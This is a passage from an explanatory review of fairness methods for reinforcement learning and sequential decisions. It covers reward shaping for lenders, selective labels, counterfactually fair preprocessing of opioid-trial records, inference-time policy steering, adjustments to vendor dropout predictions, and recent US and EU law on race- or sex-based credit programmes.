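Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, model a designer who can only pay the decision-maker. Both parties earn rewards in the same MDP, $R^P$ for the designer and $R^A$ for the decision-maker. The designer announces bonuses $R^B(s,a)\ge 0$ for particular actions in particular states, and the decision-maker then picks the policy with the highest return for itself, bonuses included. If $V(\pi,R)$ is the expected total of reward $R$ under policy $\pi$, the designer's problem is

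$$\max_{R^B}\;V(\pi,R^P)\quad\text{where }\pi\text{ maximises }V(\pi,R^A+R^B)\text{ and }\sum_{s,a}R^B(s,a)\le B$$

The budget $B$ limits the bonuses on offer, though the method also works with a limit on actual payments.

In one example, the decision-maker's favourite policy earns it 8 and the designer 2. The designer would prefer a policy that earns the decision-maker 6 and the designer 5, but this would take a bonus of 2 and the budget is 1. The best policy for the designer within that budget earns the decision-maker 7 and the designer 3.5. It takes a bonus of 1, which brings the decision-maker's total back to 8.

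Finding the best bonuses becomes hard when there are many to choose from. Suppose a regulator has a budget of 10, and a bank rejects everyone in three equally common score bands of group 2. A bonus of 7 would get the bank to lend to band 1, which is worth 10 to the regulator. Bands 2 and 3 would each require a bonus of 5 and are each worth 7. Band 1 offers the most value per unit of bonus, but choosing it leaves only 3 units, which is too little for another band. Bands 2 and 3 together use the whole budget and are worth 14. This is an example of the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of limited capacity. Ben-Porat and colleagues use the knapsack problem to prove that the designer's problem is NP-hard.

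They also give fast approximate methods for two kinds of MDP: those where chance plays no role, and those where the states form a tree, with only one route to each state. In a tree, a designer who spends slightly more than $B$ can do at least as well as the best plan that stays within $B$. The standard lending example fits neither kind, because repayment depends on chance and a score can reach the same state by rising then falling or by falling then rising. Treating each applicant's full history as the state would turn lending into a tree, but the number of histories multiplies with every round.

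The designer's own reward, like any other per-step reward, can't target the absolute gap between the groups. Choosing bonuses is much easier if the designer already knows exactly which policy the bank should follow. In *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024) cite earlier work that uses a linear program to find suitable bonuses for a given policy.

### When the bank responds differently

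Wu and colleagues mainly study what happens if the designer has misjudged the decision-maker. Bonuses of exactly 5 for bands 2 and 3 leave the bank indifferent, and Ben-Porat and colleagues assume that an indifferent decision-maker does what the designer prefers. If the bank instead keeps rejecting both bands, the regulator gets nothing. The bank will also reject both bands if each loan actually costs it 5.1. A bank may also make mistakes. In the usual model, the probability of a mistake falls exponentially with the amount the bank loses by making it, so mistakes are most common when the bonus is only just large enough to change the bank's best choice.

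The regulator can remedy this by leaving a margin. With a budget of 11, it can offer 5.5 for each of the two bands, and the bank still lends if the regulator has underestimated the bank's costs by less than 0.5. With a budget of 10, the regulator cannot leave a margin on both bands. It could offer all 10 for band 1 to be safe, but that option is worth 10 instead of 14.

Wu and colleagues prove that bonuses with such a margin exist whenever the designer can get the best result without using the whole budget. If no such bonuses exist, the designer can't guarantee the best result against a decision-maker who resolves ties unfavourably. Their method was more robust than the standard one in every test and took a reasonable amount of computing time. But their main application is computer security, where a defender uses decoys to mislead attackers, so the tests don't show how large a margin a regulator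 would need for a bank.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

A bank that doesn't know the dynamics can learn them by trial and error. But it never sees whether rejected applicants would have repaid (the *selective labels* problem), so its measure of recall depends on predictions that may be wrong.

In their paper on selective labels, Valdrighi and colleagues work out how much the errors matter. For the gap in the share of qualified people, the relationship is

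$$\text{measured gap}=\text{true gap}+(r_1\varepsilon_1-r_2\varepsilon_2)$$

where $r_g$ is the rejection rate in group $g$ and $\varepsilon_g$ is the average amount by which the predictions overestimate the rejected people in that group. Suppose 70% of group 1 and 60% of group 2 are qualified. The bank rejects half of group 2 and overestimates those people by 12 percentage points, while its predictions for group 1 are right on average. It then measures 66% for group 2, and a true gap of 10 points looks like 4. An algorithm that minimises the measured gap may learn to exploit such errors without treating anyone more fairly.

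The formula suggests improving the predictions and rejecting fewer people in the group where predictions are unreliable. SELLF, a method Valdrighi and colleagues published in May 2026, does both. It builds on PPO and uses A-PPO's penalty for large gaps, but applies the penalty once the measured gap exceeds half the limit, which leaves room for prediction errors.

SELLF checks its predictions for rejected applicants by weighting the approved ones. If the bank approves a random 10% of the people with a certain score, each approved person represents nine rejected ones. These estimates become unreliable when a few people have very large weights, so SELLF also penalises policies whose approved and rejected applicants are very different. This penalty encourages the bank to give doubtful applicants some chance of a loan.

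The theory assumes overlap, which here means that anyone the bank might reject must have had some chance of approval, now or under an earlier policy. The bank therefore has to make some loans it expects to lose money on.

In the lending simulation where a default costs four times as much as a repayment earns, SELLF reduced the recall gap from ordinary PPO's 0.38 to 0.03. This gap was slightly smaller than that of the A-PPO version that received everyone's true outcomes, and SELLF left the bank with 89 more on average. The bank still had about 380 less than under ordinary PPO. A variant of SELLF that rejects anyone with less than a 25% chance of approval violates the overlap assumption, but some violation seems tolerable, because the variant's recall gap was only 0.05 and it left the bank with 80 more than SELLF did.

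In another simulation, a school chose students for a programme that prepares them for a Brazilian national exam, aiming to equalise the groups' chances of passing. No method brought the gap below the target of 0.05. The gap was 0.12 with SELLF, 0.15 with PPO, and 0.12 even with A-PPO given the true outcomes. The students' starting points and the transition dynamics mattered more than the school's choices, so a better policy could do little unless the environment changed.

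SELLF also has to experiment on real applicants. Valdrighi and colleagues concede that this may be unacceptable when the stakes are high, and they leave for future work a version that learns from past records.

### Changing past records before an algorithm learns from them

Researchers developed two methods for past records using data from PowerED, an American trial with patients at risk of harm from opioids. Each week for 12 weeks, a learning algorithm assigned each patient a short automated call, a longer recorded call or a 20-minute call with a counsellor, based partly on how much pain the patient reported. Earlier research suggests that Hispanic patients often report fewer pain conditions for cultural reasons, so such an algorithm might give them too few counsellor calls even if ethnicity isn't one of its inputs.

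*Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for counterfactual fairness, which requires that a patient would have received the same decision if they had belonged to another group. The method replaces each patient's state with a list of states, one for each group the patient might have belonged to. Suppose the average pain score in the first week is 6 in group 1 and 4 in group 2. A patient in group 2 who reports 5 is one point above that group's average, so the same patient in group 1 would have reported 7. The new state is the pair (7, 5). A patient in group 1 who reports 7 gets the same pair, so an algorithm that sees only the pairs can't treat these two patients differently.

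For later weeks, the method needs a model $\hat\mu(s,a,z)$ that predicts the next state from the current state $s$, the action $a$ and the group $z$. The estimated state in another group $z'$ is

$$\hat s_t(z')=s_t-\hat\mu(s_{t-1},a_{t-1},z)+\hat\mu\bigl(\hat s_{t-1}(z'),a_{t-1},z'\bigr)$$

Suppose the patient gets a counsellor call. The model predicts a score of 4.5 for this patient next week, and 6 for a patient in group 1 who reported 7 and got the same call. The patient reports 4, half a point below the prediction, so the method also lowers the estimate for group 1 by half a point, to 5.5. The next pair is (5.5, 4). The method changes the rewards in a similar way and averages them over the groups. An ordinary algorithm then learns from the new records without any fairness constraint. Wang and colleagues prove that if the dynamics stay the same over time, the best policy of this kind needs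 only the current list of states, not the patient's whole history.

The method assumes that no unrecorded factor influences both the decisions and what happens next. This holds in PowerED, where an algorithm made the decisions from recorded information, but it often fails when people make them. The method also assumes that a person's deviation from the prediction would be just as large if they belonged to another group. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, August 2026) replaces this with the weaker assumption that the person would keep the same rank in the other group. A patient whose score is higher than 80% of comparable scores in group 2 gets the score that is higher than 80% of comparable scores in group 1. This works even if scores vary more in one group than in the other, but it takes more computation.

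Both teams tested their methods on the records of 207 PowerED patients. The table shows the later team's estimates of how many decisions would change if a patient belonged to the other group.

| Policy | Education | Ethnicity | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the patient's group | 45% | 46% | 66% | 35% |
| Ignores the patient's group | 17% | 17% | 6% | 13% |
| 2025 method | 14% | 18% | 7% | 10% |
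| 2026 method | 11% | 10% | 9% | 10% |

Ignoring the group already removes most of the unfairness. The 2026 method improves on this for education, ethnicity and age but not for sex. This may be because sex has little influence on the pain scores, so estimation errors outweigh the benefit. Zhang and colleagues also used their own method to estimate what patients would have reported in another group, which may favour that method in the comparison. In simulations where they knew the true answers and the older assumption did not hold, the 2026 method was fairer than every alternative except choosing at random.

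It is hard to tell from the records how much this fairness reduces a policy's value. Choosing calls at random had an estimated value of about 57.0, and all the other policies were between 57.2 and 57.5, with standard deviations of at least 0.5. The 2026 method also can't yet handle limited resources, although the original trial was meant to save counsellors' time.

Whether either method is appropriate depends on why the groups differ. If the assumptions hold exactly, the lists of states have the same distribution in every group, so a policy that uses them from the start also satisfies decision parity. Parity makes sense if one group reports less pain than it feels. In lending, however, the methods could treat a group 2 applicant with a 50% chance of repaying the same as a group 1 applicant with a 70% chance. A bank that approved both could cause the kind of harm from overlending that Liu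 and colleagues described.

The methods also take past decisions as given. If patients in one group are worse off because they got fewer counsellor calls in earlier weeks, the new policy doesn't make up for it. The methods also rely on calculating what someone's state would have been in another group, and there are doubts about what changing a person's group means.

### Steering a policy that is already trained

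A designer may also inherit a trained policy that is too expensive to train again. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, leave such a policy as it is and adjust its choices while it is in use. They train a separate neural network, QFair, to score actions by how much they would add to the Gini welfare function, which gives the most weight to the lowest return. The adjusted policy is

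$$\pi'(a\mid s,Z)\propto\pi(a\mid s)\,e^{\lambda Q(s,Z,a)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the original policy, $Q$ is the welfare score, $Z$ records how much each objective has received so far, and $\lambda$ controls the strength of the adjustment. A designer can change $\lambda$ without retraining anything.

Suppose the original policy chooses action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time. If $\lambda Q$ is 2 points higher for B, the adjusted policy chooses B 45% of the time. But if the original policy chose B only 0.1% of the time, the same adjustment raises this to only 0.7%. Steering works best when the original policy already chooses the fairer action reasonably often.

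The method requires access to the original policy's action probabilities and to the separate reward for each objective. QFair also needs data from the original policy with some random actions mixed in. Siddique and colleagues prove that the formula gives the best small change to the original policy under an approximation of the welfare objective, not that it gives the fairest policy overall.

In practice, the scores are rescaled to have the same spread in every situation. With only two actions, such as approving or rejecting a loan, the two scores always end up the same distance apart. The adjustment would then be equally strong whether a loan mattered a lot for fairness or hardly at all, so a lender would need a different way to scale the scores.

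The tests concern fairness among objectives, not groups of people. In the simulation with sea otters and abalone, steered policies kept the two populations more balanced than policies trained for fairness from the start. Steering was less successful in a simulation where an agent harvests four crops. Ordinary PPO earned a total return of 700, almost all of it from one crop. Steering raised the total to 804, but raised the return from the worst crop only from 0.01 to 0.03. PPO trained directly on Gini welfare earned 483 in total but 52 from the worst crop. Perhaps the original policy harvested the neglected crops so rarely that reweighting its choices could not raise their returns much.

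### Systems bought from a vendor

A college that buys an early warning system gets predictions of which students will drop out, and advisors contact those who seem at risk. The vendor chooses the data, the definition of success and the model. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (September 2026) tested what a college can achieve by adjusting the predictions afterwards.

They used the records of 168,550 students at a public college in Ontario, about 42% of them international. They had no access to the vendor's model, so they trained a replica of the same general type and treated it as a black box. The replica used information available at enrolment to predict whether a student would complete the programme in the allowed time. They applied six published fairness adjustments and measured the results on 42,138 students whose records were not used in training.

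The usual language of fairness is misleading here, because a "favourable" prediction of success takes a student off the advisors' list. The table shows how three adjustments affect domestic and international students. Missed students are those who the system predicted would succeed but who didn't.

| Adjustment | Predicted to succeed (domestic / international) | Share of unsuccessful students missed (domestic / international) |
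|---|---|---|
| None | 76% / 92% | 44% / 56% |
| Change borderline predictions in favour of the smaller group | 71% / 92% | 38% / 58% |
| Correct predictions for the smaller group that seem biased | 76% / 96% | 44% / 77% |
| Aim for a 50% success prediction in every group | 47% / 44% | 16% / 9% |

The second and third rows show adjustments that treat the smaller group as disadvantaged. International students are the smaller group, but they already had the higher predicted success rate, so both adjustments widened the gap. When McConvey and colleagues set the borderline method to favour the group with the lower predicted success rate, the gap fell from 16 to about 9 points, but the share of unsuccessful domestic students that the system missed rose from 44% to 50%. Making the same switch in the bias correction changed nothing.

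To equalize prediction rates, the college must flag about half of all students, but its advisors can reach only roughly 8% to 25%. They therefore can't meet individually with every flagged student, though the college might be able to text them all. The adjustment's usefulness depends on the kind of help flagged students receive, which the college controls even if it can't change the model.

Another adjustment aimed to recognise successful women and men equally often. It reduced the gap between their recognition rates from 3.5 points to 0.3, but only by predicting success for nearly everyone. The system then missed 84% of unsuccessful women, up from 56%, and 73% of unsuccessful men, up from 41%. McConvey and colleagues call adjustments "fairness theatre" when they improve a fairness measure but leave students no better off. The remaining two methods changed few predictions or none. All six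 methods still served students of unknown gender poorly, though the test data included only 42 of them.

The study covers one college, and the team can't check how closely the replica matches the vendor's model. The decision to treat the smaller group as disadvantaged also came from the team's own implementation, and a careful college might have noticed the mistake by comparing prediction rates. The results are therefore better evidence that default settings can backfire than that adjusting outputs never helps. McConvey and colleagues recommend contracts that require information about the training data, regular audits and a right to have the model retrained. A college can ask for these when it next buys a system, but it may have little bargaining power.

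### Laws on rewards that depend on race or sex

Many methods in this field treat people differently by group, which the law may not allow. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex and several other characteristics. But it allows "special purpose credit programs" for economically disadvantaged people or special social needs, as NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* explains. Lenders could use this exception to direct credit to groups that had faced discrimination.

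The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation under the Act, sharply narrowed the exception on April 22, 2026. Under the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for such a programme. The ban applies to for-profit lenders and took effect on July 21, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

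Under the same rule, the Act doesn't recognise disparate-impact liability, which is liability for neutral-looking practices that harm one group more than another. A lender therefore has less legal reason to change an unconstrained policy that produces a large gap in approval rates.

In June, the CFPB also withdrew its 2020 guidance on how to offer these programmes (PYMNTS, 2026, *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers*). On August 25, federal regulators issued guidance forbidding the programmes, and *Banks ended aid to minority borrowers before official ban* (Place, 2026) reports that some banks had already ended theirs. The legal position could still change. On October 29, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged the April rule in federal court (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*),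 the second lawsuit against the rule (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*).

These rules probably prevent American lenders from using a bonus for each loan to a particular racial group, because a bank could respond to the bonus only by treating applicants differently by race. Group-specific cutoffs and learned reward corrections that depend on race or sex have the same problem. Methods that change past records may have it too, even though their purpose is equal treatment, because they use each person's group to calculate the state on which the decision depends.

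EU law is more permissive in principle. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 and a 2004 directive on equal treatment of women and men require member states to prohibit discrimination in access to goods and services. Both also allow member states to adopt specific measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to race or sex. The directives give this permission to states, so national law determines whether a bank may take such measures on its own.

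A designer can avoid much of the legal difficulty by rewarding loans according to a criterion such as income or credit score, but this is less precise. Suppose that 60% of group 2 and 20% of group 1 have low scores, and that group 1 is nine times as large. A bonus for each loan to a low scorer covers three times as large a share of group 2 as of group 1. But three quarters of the people covered belong to group 1, so if the bank lends to everyone covered, the designer pays four bonuses for each loan that goes to group 2.
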